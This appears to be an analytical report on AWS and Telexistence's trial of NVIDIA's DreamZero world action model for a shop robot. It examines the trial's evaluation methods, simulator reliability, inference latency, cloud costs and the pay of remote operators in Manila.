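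The same exercise raised the score of a policy built on a vision-language model from 77.0% to 81.1%. A policy built on an image generator reached 80.0% with it. Yu and colleagues conclude that learning about the future helps, but that neither a video generator nor generated images are necessary. *AR-WAM* (2026) similarly attributes the benefit in FastWAM's original results to predicting the future during training rather than during operation.

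This challenges the reasoning behind DreamZero more than its results. If a VLA can get most of the benefit from an extra training exercise, a shop robot needn't spend time and computing power on video. But Yu and colleagues tested variations of familiar tasks in simulators, whereas NVIDIA's strongest results involve real robots and movements absent from the training data. Nobody seems to have repeated NVIDIA's tests with a VLA trained with that exercise.

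A robot could also use both kinds of model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a VLA generated eight possible movements, and a separate world model predicted their results and selected one. This raised success from 65% to 77% on the 16 main tasks. With new objects or new kinds of movement, success stayed near zero, because the world model can't select a good movement if the VLA doesn't generate one.

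#### Newer models

NVIDIA runs a public leaderboard called RoboLab, on which policies control a simulated Franka arm in 120 tasks. Unlike the AgiBot tests, it counts completed tasks. In early December 2026 the results included these:

| Policy | Type | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | Not given | 86.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% |
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 27.3 billion | 46.2% |
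| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | World action model | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | World action model | 14 billion | 25.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 3 billion | 7.2% |

π0.5 and DreamZero each made 1,200 attempts, and a gap of 2.3 points between them is small enough to be chance. π0.5 did better when the instruction depended on an object's colour, size or type, and DreamZero did better when the robot had to stack things or turn them the right way up. This fits the idea that a vision-language model helps a robot recognise objects and a video model helps it move them.

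Newer models of both kinds have outperformed DreamZero. One of them, NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, builds on Cosmos 3, a model trained on 348 million videos and 8 million samples of movement, according to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*. Developers are also making VLAs much bigger. *ScaleVLA* (2026) tests some that build on models with up to 552 billion parameters.

DreamZero ranks higher on RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of policies on real robots. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists it among the world action models near the top, but warns that some of the policies there have had few tests. The post finds no clear winner across the leaderboards and attributes π0.5's lasting success largely to its tens of thousands of hours of robot data.

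General-purpose AI models may soon matter more than the competition between VLAs and world action models. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts on ten RoboLab tasks, compared with 18 for π0.5 and 17 for DreamZero. None of these models had trained on the test tasks. Telexistence can fine-tune a policy on its own recordings, which should narrow the gap, but GPT-6 Astra would now be an obvious model to include when comparing policies for the till.

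## How the model was adapted to the store robot and tested

DreamZero had learned to control an AgiBot G1, and the trial team had to teach it to control Telexistence's TX-G2. Both robots have two arms, but a policy produces a list of numbers, one for each joint, and the same list can move the two robots differently. For example, the fifth number might control the elbow on one and the wrist on the other. The cameras also show the arms from different positions. The team hoped to keep DreamZero's ability to predict how a block or bottle moves when a gripper lifts it, since that depends much less on the robot's joints.

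### What the team retrained

AWS started from what it calls the "DROID-AgiBot checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters), which it describes as trained on the AgiBot G1. The name is a little puzzling, because NVIDIA trained one version of DreamZero on its AgiBot recordings and a separate one on DROID. If this checkpoint combined the two, NVIDIA's published scores for the AgiBot version may not apply to it.

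NVIDIA retrained most of the video model to create DreamZero, according to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. It updated the main network and the small parts that translate joint positions and movements into a form the network can use. It did not change the parts that process the written instruction and compress the images. NVIDIA also tried a method that needs fewer computing resources, which trains a small set of added parameters, but got worse results.

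The team probably retrained the main network as well as the part that produces movements, since AWS reports that the error in the predicted video fell smoothly and that the video looked better after longer training. AWS describes its own method only as "action-head full-parameter training", which, read literally, would mean that the team retrained only the part that produces movements.

The training runs whose length AWS gives lasted 1,000 or 2,000 steps. NVIDIA used 50,000 steps for each of its three single-task versions, such as the one for folding shirts. AWS doesn't say how many examples each step used, so the difference in total examples may be larger or smaller than the difference in steps. Even so, more training might well have improved the version of DreamZero that Telexistence tested.

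### The simulator and the other measures

The simulator, Genie Sim 3.0, comes from AgiBot, the maker of the G1. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Genie Sim 3.0* that the simulator and the policy run as separate programs that exchange images and movement commands during a closed-loop test. The simulator periodically checks whether the robot has finished the task and ends the attempt if the robot succeeds or runs out of time.

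The team used five measures in all:

| Measure | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The prediction error that the software reduces during training | It can fall because the model memorises the recordings |
| Generated video | A review of the camera images that DreamZero predicts | A believable video may show the wrong task |
| Offline error | A comparison of predicted movements with an operator's | A mistake doesn't affect the next image |
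| Closed-loop success | The share of attempts in which the virtual robot does the task | The virtual robot may behave differently from the real one |
| AI judge | A model that interprets images and decides whether an attempt succeeded | It may misread the scene |

The task was to pick up a block of a particular colour, but the AI reviewer that filtered the trial's recordings had trouble telling blue from purple. If the judge had the same trouble, it might pass a robot that picked up the wrong block. AWS calls the judge's verdicts coherent but doesn't report checking them against human verdicts. A simulator stores the colour and position of every block, so ordinary software could check the result without using images.

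### Block picking in the simulator

For the first tests, the team fine-tuned DreamZero on clean data from the simulator itself. The best of four versions picked up a block in 45% of attempts, although the team had trained it only on placing movements. Another version, trained on picking for 2,000 steps, succeeded in 35%. AWS suggests that placing movements contain a richer set of skills, which carry over to picking.

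A simpler explanation may be that the placing recordings begin before the robot has picked up the block, which would have given the model plenty of examples of picking too. The four versions also differed in their number of training steps and in which joints DreamZero controlled. AWS doesn't give these details for the best version, so it may have come first because of those differences, or by chance, rather than because of the placing movements.

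How much luck could matter depends on the number of attempts, which the write-up doesn't give. As an illustration, suppose each version made 20 attempts, so that one succeeded nine times and the other seven. The Wilson formula, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for small robot tests, gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

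Here $\hat p$ is the measured success rate, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z$ is about 1.96 for a 95% range. The table uses three invented values of $n$ to show how the ranges would narrow if the team had made more attempts.

| Attempts per version | Range for a score of 45% | Range for a score of 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26–66% | 18–57% |
| 100 | 36–55% | 26–45% |
| 400 | 40–50% | 30–40% |

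With 20 attempts, the ranges are far too wide to rank the two versions. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 attempts per task for close comparisons, but these two ranges would overlap even with 100. According to *Physical AI* (2026), an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 attempts with each policy. The same calculation gives about 376 for 35% and 45%.

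The write-up also gives no score for DreamZero before fine-tuning. NVIDIA reports "non-trivial performance" in Genie Sim 3.0 for a version of DreamZero trained only on real recordings, so the starting checkpoint may already have been able to pick up some blocks. It's unclear how much of the 45% came from the team's work.

It is also unclear which virtual robot DreamZero controlled. Yin and colleagues list AgiBot's G1 and G2 as the robots in the simulator, and their ready-made training data comes from those two. AWS reports that nobody had matched the TX-G2's joints to those of the virtual robot, which suggests it wasn't a TX-G2. If so, the 45% is mainly a result for an AgiBot robot. AWS counts the move from the G1 to the TX-G2 as a success, but its evidence would then consist of lower prediction errors on Telexistence's recordings and include no completed tasks.

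### Why training on real recordings led to 0%

The team next fine-tuned DreamZero on recordings of the real TX-G2 picking up blocks and tested it in the simulator, where it never succeeded. To find out why, the team compared the joint positions in 21 real recordings with those in the simulator's data.

The real recordings showed only the right arm working, so DreamZero had no examples to follow if the left arm had to pick up the block. The joints covered different ranges of angles, and the two datasets recorded them on different scales, so the numbers DreamZero received in the simulator were unlike those in its training. There was also no joint mapping, a list that matches each joint of the real robot to one on the virtual robot.

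The missing mapping could cause a score of zero by itself. Suppose DreamZero had learned to pick up every block with the TX-G2. If the simulator applied the model's elbow commands to a wrist joint, the virtual arm would miss every time, just as it would with a version that had learned nothing. Since both would score 0%, the test provides very little evidence of how DreamZero would perform on the real robot.

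AWS writes that these mismatches, together with noise in the recordings, "fully explained the gap". They probably explain much of it, but the team doesn't report correcting them and repeating the test, so a poor policy could still be part of the problem.

Engineers can check for a faulty set-up without training a model. They can take a recording of the operator picking up a block, put a virtual block in the same place, and replay the recorded joint positions on the virtual robot. If the virtual arm doesn't reach the block, no policy trained on those recordings can get a meaningful score.

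A test on the real TX-G2 would be even more informative. The team could put coloured blocks in front of it and count how many DreamZero picks up. The blocks don't move while the arm waits for its next command, so slow responses would matter less than they might in a shop. Twenty attempts would be enough to tell a policy that never works from one that works half the time. If DreamZero failed all 20, the 95% range for its true success rate would be 0–16%.

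### How well simulators predict real results

A policy trained on real recordings can do well in Genie Sim if the virtual robot and scene match the real ones. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 combinations of robot and task. The team fine-tuned the vision-language-action model (VLA) π0.5 on real recordings of each task, then tested it on the real robot and in the simulator. The two scores differed by 4 points out of 100 on average and by 11 at most. Their correlation was 0.97, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly.

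They copied each real arrangement of objects into the simulator, used the same scoring rules, and made the same number of attempts in both places. For most of the combinations, they also adjusted the simulator to match how the real robot's joints respond to commands. In the 14 combinations scored both before and after this adjustment, the average gap between simulated and real scores fell from 5.5 to 4.4 points, so the scores already agreed fairly well without it. The fine details of the physics seem to have mattered less than having the right robot in the right scene, which the trial lacked.

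Yang and colleagues work on the simulator they were testing, so they have an interest in a good result. Their correlation also compares the scores of one type of model across many tasks, and a simulator can do well on that by scoring hard tasks low and easy tasks high. Stacking blocks was hard in both places, with a score of 0.24, while sorting fruit scored 1.00 on the robot and 0.90 in the simulator. Telexistence wanted to know which of two models is better at the same task, which this correlation doesn't measure.

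Simulators seem to be less reliable at that. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ranked five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, using three simulators and a real robot arm. The average correlation between the simulated and real rankings was 0.40 for the worst simulator and 0.70 for the best. Fine-tuning the models first on a little data from the best simulator raised the correlation to 0.875, though too much fine-tuning can hide how badly a model performs when conditions change. The real ranking is uncertain because each model made only five real attempts at each task under each kind of change to the scene.

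All five models in that comparison were VLAs. A simulator might be less reliable for ranking a VLA against DreamZero, because DreamZero also has to predict the simulator's artificial-looking images.

Telexistence could use both a simulator and real tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a few real attempts with many simulated ones and still give a reliable range for real performance. In a simple version, suppose a policy succeeds in 45% of 1,000 simulated scenes. Engineers then recreate 30 of those scenes with a real robot, and its success rate is 10 percentage points lower than in the simulated versions of the same 30. Their best estimate of the policy's real success rate would be 35%. This method wouldn't have helped with the trial's 0%, because a simulator in which every attempt fails gives no information about which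 real attempts would succeed.

### Bottle picking at the till

The team had no simulator for the till work, so it used offline error to evaluate the model. On the cashier recordings, the average error was 55.6% lower after 2,000 training steps than after 1,000. AWS does not report the error values themselves.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because offline error squares the difference between each predicted movement and the recorded one. If the squared error falls to 44.4% of its earlier value, the typical error falls only to √0.444, or about 67%. In an invented example, if DreamZero's joint angles had typically been 3 degrees off, they would now be 2 degrees off. With an arm 60 centimetres long, an error of 2 degrees at the shoulder moves the gripper by about 2 centimetres, which could be enough to knock over a bottle. The same error at the last wrist joint would hardly move the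 gripper, but the average gives both errors equal weight.

AWS shows the error for each joint in one recording, Episode 442. Longer training reduced the error in most of the active joints, especially J14 and J15, but increased it in J7 and J10. AWS doesn't identify the joints by name. If J7 or J10 is important for the grip, DreamZero might drop more bottles despite its lower average error.

It also matters whether DreamZero had already trained on the recordings used for this measurement, but the write-up does not specify this. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested models trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a ball-picking task. The models trained on the fewest demonstrations reproduced those demonstrations most closely but performed worst on the robot.

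#### When lower error means more success

Research gives some support to the cashier result. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared five versions of a VLA that differed only in their number of training steps. The lower a version's offline error, the more often it succeeded in a simulator. The 2,000-step version of DreamZero is therefore probably better than the 1,000-step version, although the VLA had trained for far longer, between 20,000 and 100,000 steps.

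The same measure failed when the versions differed in the amount of training data, because those with lower error tended to succeed less often. Across all 27 models in the study, the correlation between the error and success rankings was −0.61, where −1 would be ideal. The trial team also found that some versions with higher error did better on its simulated blocks than others with lower error.

One reason is that offline error, like the training objective, counts a harmless detour the same as a missed grip. Huang and colleagues used an AI model to find critical moments, such as a grasp, and calculated the error mainly for those, which improved the correlation to −0.87. They also allowed for small differences in timing. Telexistence could try this with little extra work, because the 1,395 bottle picks in its recordings are already marked.

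#### Failures that recordings can't reveal

Cowling compared offline error with the results of 930 attempts on a real robot arm. The kind of policy with the lowest offline error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its starting position. Offline error couldn't reveal this failure because the operator always starts to move in recordings of successful work.

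Not all the policies' errors in that experiment can be compared, because some were measured over a longer stretch of movement than others. But two VLAs, π0.5 and SmolVLA, had almost the same error over the same number of movements, yet one succeeded in 73% of its attempts and the other in 38%. Almost all of that difference came from how often the arm started, since both models succeeded a little over 70% of the time once it did.

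Picking up a bottle may be especially hard to judge from recordings. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 281 policies to pick up a network cable's connector and plug it in, and made about 1,700 attempts on a real robot. They then tried 67 offline measures. Five measures of how smooth and direct the predicted movements were correlated with how often the robot plugged the connector in, but only within one family of policies.

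None of the 67 tracked how often the robot picked up the connector. Abbas and colleagues suspect that a grasp usually fails when the hand first touches the object, and a recording can't show what the policy's own touch would have done. The same would apply to DreamZero grasping the bottle. The 55.6% may mean that DreamZero imitates an operator's reach more closely, but Telexistence can't infer from it how many bottles the robot would pick up.

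### DreamZero against Telexistence's own models

The trial was meant to test whether DreamZero would outperform the VLAs that Telexistence already uses, but the write-up reports no direct comparison. It gives no success rate or offline error for any of Telexistence's VLAs, on either the blocks or the bottles, and doesn't explain why.

Offline errors rank different kinds of policy badly, so comparing them wouldn't have settled the question. But the team could have run a VLA in the simulator, and Genie Sim 3.0 already works with several common ones. Yin and colleagues tested four VLAs on a task with the same name as the trial's, pick_block_color. The models scored 0.49, 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96.

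These scores aren't directly comparable with DreamZero's 45%, because the VLAs controlled an AgiBot G2 and had trained on different data. The simulator's scores can also include partial credit, so 0.87 doesn't necessarily mean that the robot succeeded 87% of the time. The scores suggest that 45% may be low for this kind of task, but they don't prove that Telexistence's VLAs would have beaten DreamZero. Only testing a VLA under the same conditions as DreamZero could confirm whether 45% is low.

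In *Agentic World Action Models*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) made the kind of comparison that the trial lacks. They trained DreamZero and π0.5 on the same demonstrations for each task and tested both in the same way. In a simulator with 50 tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 41.3% of attempts and DreamZero in 25.6%. On eight tasks with real robots, DreamZero scored an average of 46.0% and π0.5 43.6%, including partial credit.

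DreamZero's small lead came from the four tasks on a robot with human-like hands, where it averaged 32.7% and π0.5 averaged 20.7%. On the four tasks with simple grippers, π0.5 led by 66.5% to 59.3%. π0.5 was also better at packing a backpack, the task most like bagging shopping, with 49.7% to DreamZero's 36.7%. Liu and colleagues had little reason to favour π0.5, since several work at NVIDIA and they were presenting a new model that beat both.

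*OpenWAM* (2026) also finds that neither type of model is better overall. World action models did better than VLAs in conditions like those in their training, but worse in unfamiliar ones. That could favour DreamZero at a shop counter, where little changes from day to day, but it is nearly the opposite of what NVIDIA found in its own tests. Results depend so much on the robot and the task that Telexistence can't rely on published research to choose between the models.

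Telexistence's chief technology officer, Genki Sano, argues that the trial was valuable anyway because the company learned "exactly what to invest in next". He says this clarity "is worth far more than a benchmark number". AWS adds that the team built the whole process, from data conversion to testing, within weeks, and that other robot makers could use it to try out new models.

The team showed that it could train DreamZero on Telexistence's recordings, and it found specific problems to fix, such as the missing joint mapping. Comparing DreamZero with a VLA in the simulator might have been worthless, because a VLA trained on the same real recordings could have scored 0% too. These lessons are mostly about how to prepare and test a model, and they don't establish that DreamZero would do the shop work better than Telexistence's existing programs.

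A useful comparison on the real robot needn't be large. The team could arrange the bottles identically for DreamZero and a VLA, let each make one attempt, and repeat with other arrangements. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 as the number of matched pairs needed to detect a 20-point difference, though the number depends on how often the two policies get different results. If each attempt takes two minutes, including resetting the bottles, all 114 attempts would take less than four hours.

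## Whether the model is fast enough to control a robot

DreamZero took about 583 milliseconds per step on the B200 server. It took roughly eight times as long on the other AWS server in the trial, which has NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 chips. AWS describes the faster time as "near the range needed for real-time control". AWS doesn't define a step, but the figure is close to NVIDIA's times for computing a whole action chunk. If AWS meant one denoising step, a chunk that needs four steps would take about 2.3 seconds.

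### Why predicting video takes so long

DreamZero turns random noise into a chunk of video and movements over 16 denoising steps. In each step the network runs twice, once with the written instruction and once without, and the software uses the difference to make the prediction follow the instruction more closely. Each chunk therefore takes 32 passes through a model with 14 billion parameters. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* reports that on a single chip, one chunk took about 5.7 seconds to compute and kept the arm moving for only 1.6 seconds.

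NVIDIA found that leaving out the video hardly sped up DreamZero, because most of the delay comes from the number of denoising steps and the depth of the network, and neither changes when the model produces only movements. Models designed to work without predicted video save more time. *Privileged Foresight Distillation* (2026) estimates that one such model, FastWAM, would take 786 milliseconds per chunk if it also generated video, about three times as long as it takes without video.

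### How the arm keeps moving

A robot can keep moving while the computer works, because NVIDIA's controller carries out one chunk of movements while DreamZero computes the next from the latest camera images. AWS doesn't give the chunk length for the trial, so the example below uses NVIDIA's settings of 48 movements at 30 per second, or 1.6 seconds per chunk.

Suppose DreamZero needs 583 milliseconds to respond to camera images of the counter. By the time the new chunk of movements arrives, the first 17 are out of date, so the controller skips them. The rest last about one second, and the next chunk arrives 583 milliseconds after the first, before they run out. By then, the arm's movements are based on images nearly 1.2 seconds old.

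If DreamZero starts on each chunk as soon as it finishes the last, the arm never runs out of movements as long as

$$2L \le \frac{H}{f}$$

where $L$ is the delay, $H$ is the number of movements in a chunk and $f$ is the number per second. With NVIDIA's settings, the delay can be up to 800 milliseconds.

| Delay | Movements out of date on arrival | Oldest view the arm follows |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 4 of 48 | 0.3 seconds |
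| 350 ms | 10 of 48 | 0.7 seconds |
| 583 ms | 17 of 48 | 1.2 seconds |
| About 4.7 seconds | All 48 | The arm runs out of movements |

The slower server takes 4.7 seconds to produce each chunk, so the robot would have to wait for each one and then carry it out from the beginning. It would move for 1.6 seconds out of every 6.3.

NVIDIA aims for a delay below about 200 milliseconds so that the arm can both move smoothly and react to changes. The trial's best time is almost three times that.

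### How to make the model faster

NVIDIA cut the time from 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds by combining several methods. The table shows their cumulative effect on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, with times calculated from the published speed-ups.

| Method, added to those above it | Speed-up | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1× | 5.2 seconds |
| Running the two passes at once on two chips | 1.8× | 3.2 seconds |
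| Caching | 5.4× | 1.1 seconds |
| Compilation | 10.9× | 520 ms |
| Other software tuning | 14.8× | 390 ms |
| Storing numbers less precisely | 16.6× | 340 ms |
| One denoising step | 38× | 150 ms |

With caching, the software reuses the network's latest prediction for the next few denoising steps when the predictions from two steps in a row point in nearly the same direction. This cuts the number of steps that need the network from 16 to about four.

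Without compilation, the server's main processor sends the graphics chip many small instructions one at a time, and the chip often waits for the next one. Compilation merges some of these instructions and records the sequence so that the chip can replay it. The software recompiles several times during the robot's first attempt, so a shop would want to do a trial run before customers arrive.

AWS got the time down to 583 milliseconds by using caching, compilation and four denoising steps instead of 16. That is close to the 520 milliseconds that NVIDIA's figures imply with the same optimizations. AWS doesn't mention using a less precise number format, which NVIDIA's B200 chips support, so Telexistence could probably get closer to 350 milliseconds on the same server by using one.

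#### What the fastest setting costs

Cutting the denoising steps from four to one reduces the time from 350 to 150 milliseconds, but it leaves the predicted video full of noise, and errors in the video spoil the movements. When NVIDIA tried this on the table-clearing task, average progress fell from 83% to 52%.

NVIDIA's remedy, DreamZero-Flash, is an extra stage of training in which the video contains much more noise than the movements. On average, only an eighth of the video mixture comes from the recording, compared with half in ordinary training. The model learns to produce clean movements while its prediction of the video is still noisy. After this training, it made 74% progress on the task with one denoising step.

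The nine-point loss is smaller than the measurement uncertainty, so the true loss could be close to zero or twice as large. Clearing a table also requires little quick reaction. The faster version might do better in a test with moving objects, even if its individual movements are less accurate.

### Is 583 milliseconds nearly real time?

The model is probably fast enough for restocking. Telexistence's drink-stocking arm places at most one bottle every 48 seconds, and the shelf doesn't move. Even the slower server might almost keep up. If placing a bottle took 12 seconds of movement, stopping for each chunk would increase the total to about 47 seconds.

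Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealtimeWAM*, measured the effect of a similar delay on a real robot arm. They ran the world action model OpenWAM at its normal speed, about 640 milliseconds per chunk, and then with software that reduced this to about 65 milliseconds. The arm waited for each chunk and attempted every task 50 times at each speed.

| Task | Success at about 640 ms | Success at about 65 ms |
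|---|---|---|
| Hang a mug on a rack | 82% | 82% |
| Move a carrot from a conveyor belt to a plate | 66% | 96% |
| Move a tennis ball from the belt to a bowl | 16% | 76% |
| Stack three shuttlecocks on the belt | 4% | 68% |
| Stop a rolling can and put it in a bowl | 0% | 32% |

The belt moved at one metre a minute, so it travelled only about a centimetre during the longer delay, but that was enough to make most attempts with the tennis ball fail. The mug, which stayed still, was no harder to hang with the longer delay. Success on the belt was much lower when the delay exceeded about 90 milliseconds.

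A robot that keeps moving while the computer works out the next chunk of movements can tolerate more delay, as long as the chunks fit together. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026), from the team behind the world action model Motubrain, reports a test of this with a delay of about 800 milliseconds from camera to movement. The robot scored 20 out of 100 at picking objects off a conveyor when it waited for each chunk, and 20 again when it kept moving but switched abruptly between chunks, because the arm jerked. After the team trained the model to continue smoothly from movements already under way, the score rose to 96. Each score is an average of only five attempts, but the difference is large.

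NVIDIA describes smoothing the movements within each DreamZero chunk but does not describe blending one chunk into the next. Telexistence might therefore need to add a method like Motubrain's. Even then, moving while the model computes can make the robot somewhat less accurate. In a simulator test in *SplineWAM* (2026), it lowered an ordinary policy's success rate from 69.1% to 65.1%.

These methods work best when the scene changes predictably, such as when a conveyor moves at a constant speed. They work less well when a bottle suddenly slips out of the gripper. If it slips just after the cameras send an image, DreamZero won't receive a picture of the slip until it has finished the current chunk. With a delay of 583 milliseconds, the arm would respond between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds after the slip, but a bottle takes only 0.43 seconds to fall from a 90-centimetre counter to the floor.

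Even at 150 milliseconds, the bottle would have fallen between 11 and 44 centimetres before the arm responded. A fast policy might more realistically detect a loosening grip and tighten it. The Motubrain team still regards sudden changes as an open problem, because a model trained to continue its previous movement may keep moving towards an obstacle that appears in front of the arm.

AWS's description is therefore reasonable for careful work with objects that don't move, but too favourable for a till where customers reach across the counter. A faster program on the robot would have to stop the arm if it touched someone, regardless of what DreamZero was computing.

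The trial's success rates don't show how much the delay matters, because AWS doesn't say whether the simulator kept running while DreamZero computed. If the simulator paused, as it easily can, the delay didn't lower the 45% success rate at picking blocks.

### What happens when the model runs in the cloud

AWS timed the model on its servers and doesn't say how long data takes to travel between a shop and the data centre. The robot has to compress its camera images, send them, wait for the calculation and receive the movements. When a chunk of movements takes 583 milliseconds to compute, the other steps can take up to 217 milliseconds in total before the arm starts to run out of movements.

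A varying delay can be as troublesome as a long one, because the controller has to estimate how many movements in each new chunk will be out of date. A chunk that arrives earlier than expected does little harm, but the Motubrain team found that when one arrives later than expected, the controller starts at the wrong movement and the arm jumps.

Cloud control can still be fast. *Motubrain* (2026) reports that the model ran 11 times a second on remote servers, and that speeding it up barely reduced its success rate. Each calculation therefore took about 91 milliseconds, but in the same team's later tests the delay from camera to movement was 800 milliseconds. The two set-ups may differ, but the gap is a good reason to measure the whole delay in a shop.

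If the connection fails just after a chunk arrives, a robot with NVIDIA's settings has about one second of movements left. It then has to stop, perhaps while holding a customer's tea. Telexistence's robots already need a connection when a remote operator rescues them, but a fallen bottle in the chilled room can wait until the connection returns. An outage would matter more at the till, where a customer is waiting.

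#### The cost per robot

AWS doesn't give the server's price or say how many of its eight chips DreamZero used to control one robot. The number of robots that can share a server matters as much as the price. Suppose the server costs $100 an hour.

| Chips per robot | Robots per server | Cost per robot per hour | Cost per robot per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | $100 | $2,400 |
| 2 | 4 | $25 | $600 |
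| 1 | 8 | $12.50 | $300 |

The middle row may be the most realistic, since NVIDIA used two chips for its fastest version. Two robots couldn't quite take turns on the same chips at the trial's speed, because each would get a new chunk of movements every 1.17 seconds but finish it in about one second. Robots could share more easily if they were busy at different times, but shops in the same city tend to have their lunchtime rush at the same time.

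Telexistence would also have to pay for remote operators as long as the robots got stuck. So a cloud model would need to save a lot of labour, or run on much cheaper hardware, before a shop owner had a reason to want it.

### Smaller models for the robot or the back room

AWS expects more of the computing to move out of the cloud. Sri Elaprolu, who directs the AWS group that worked on the trial, said in SiliconANGLE's *Physical AI's moment has arrived* (2026) that as models shrink, "you can place it directly on the device". The cloud would still be used to train the models and collect what the robots learn.

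Several world action models from 2026 are already much faster than DreamZero was in the trial:

- *Language-Forcing* (2026) describes one that controls a humanoid's whole body. It takes 91 milliseconds per chunk on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for desktop computers.
- The model in *EWAM* (2026) takes 258 milliseconds on the newer RTX 5090 and produces 2.13 seconds of movement. It saves time by never turning its internal prediction into viewable images.
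- *MotionWAM* (2026) uses a single pass through its video network instead of finishing the video. On an A100, a data-centre chip, it produces 4.9 chunks a second, against 0.7 for a similar-sized model that completes the video first.
- *GlanceWAM* (2026) presents a model with only 1.6 billion parameters, which takes 48 milliseconds per chunk on an A100. It predicts future images in the background, so the arm doesn't have to wait for them.

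Liu and colleagues' method needs no further training. Their software starts to compute movements while the model is still processing the camera images, reuses results for parts of the scene that haven't changed, and spends more time on small, delicate movements than on large ones. In simulators, it made OpenWAM more than ten times as fast on an RTX 4090, and the average success rate fell by about half a percentage point.

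A desktop card could sit in a shop's back room, which would avoid sending data to a distant data centre, but the model has to fit in the card's memory. *Faster-WAM* found that three world action models, including LingBot-VA, were too big to run in full on a 24-gigabyte card. At the usual two bytes per parameter, DreamZero's 14 billion parameters alone take up 28 gigabytes. The less precise number format could cut that to about a quarter, but a desktop card would still be much slower than NVIDIA's data-centre chips.

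Computers built into robots are more limited still. *DiffWAM* (2026) ran a world action model on one of them, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, but for drone navigation, which is a different task from gripping a bottle. For robot arms, Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports that a vision-language-action model (VLA) took about 105 milliseconds per chunk on the same computer. That test used one camera, and the TX-G2's three would add to the time.

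NVIDIA's newest world action model, GR00T 2, may suit Telexistence better than DreamZero. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 95% of attempts across 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that a faster version, Turbo, takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, but doesn't specify the hardware. The same article says GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that did well in simulated robot tests, takes 18.56 seconds per response. At that speed, it could plan a job at the till but would need a faster policy to move the arm.

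AWS gives no timings for Telexistence's existing VLAs. NVIDIA says current VLAs can run more than 20 times a second on consumer graphics cards, while DreamZero needs two data-centre chips to run seven times a second. A fair comparison at the counter would let each model run at its own speed, because a VLA could correct a poor grip several times before DreamZero responded once.

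## The jobs, pay and rights of people who train robots

Telexistence's robots rely on remote operators who step in when the robots get stuck, people who record demonstrations, and reviewers who check the recordings. The best documented of these workers are the roughly 60 operators at Astro Robotics in Manila. Most public information about their pay and conditions comes from an October 2025 report by Rest of World.

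### What the work involves

Operators on rescue duty each spend much of their shift monitoring up to 50 robots for problems. According to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, a summary of the Rest of World report, this work takes more technical skill than moderating social-media posts, another job that foreign firms often send to the Philippines.

Recording demonstrations is more repetitive than rescuing robots, and it requires more care. A rescue can be clumsy as long as the bottle ends up standing, but a policy will copy a clumsy demonstration. It's unclear whether the Manila operators also recorded demonstrations for the trial, but they train robots either way because Telexistence keeps the data from every rescue. Telexistence (2026) describes remote operation as a way into physical AI as well as a backup.

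In the trial, reviewers rejected almost half of the recordings as not good enough to use. Owens sees two jobs in this work, one performing tasks cleanly for a camera and the other checking the footage. Neither job has an obvious place in a retail company, and both will need standards, training and a rate of pay.

The standards affect the operator's income if the employer pays by result. Suppose an operator earns $1 for each recording that passes. If reviewers reject half, the operator has to make two recordings to earn $1, even when a slow robot or an unclear instruction caused the rejections. With hourly pay, the employer bears the cost of rejected recordings.

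### Pay in Manila and Tokyo

The Manila operators earn between $250 and $315 a month, about the same as a call-centre agent, according to Outsource Accelerator. The table compares this with the minimum wages in October 2025, which were 695 pesos a day in Metro Manila and 1,226 yen an hour in Tokyo. It uses rough exchange rates for that month of 58 pesos and 150 yen to the dollar.

| Full-time work | Monthly pay |
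|---|---|
| Astro Robotics operator | $250–315 |
| Metro Manila minimum wage, five-day week | About $260 |
| Metro Manila minimum wage, six-day week | About $313 |
| Tokyo minimum wage, 40-hour week | About $1,420 |

The operators' pay is close to the Manila minimum wage, so many of them probably earn little more than the law requires. The bottom of the range is slightly below the minimum for a five-day week. That figure may be rounded, may be take-home pay, or may date from before July 2025, when the minimum was still 645 pesos a day.

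Working hours also affect the comparison with call centres. Many Philippine call centres serve American customers, so their staff work at night. Tokyo is one hour ahead of Manila, so a robot operator on the day shift can sleep at a normal time. But the robots run around the clock, so someone has to work the night shift. Philippine law requires employers to pay at least 10% more for work between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

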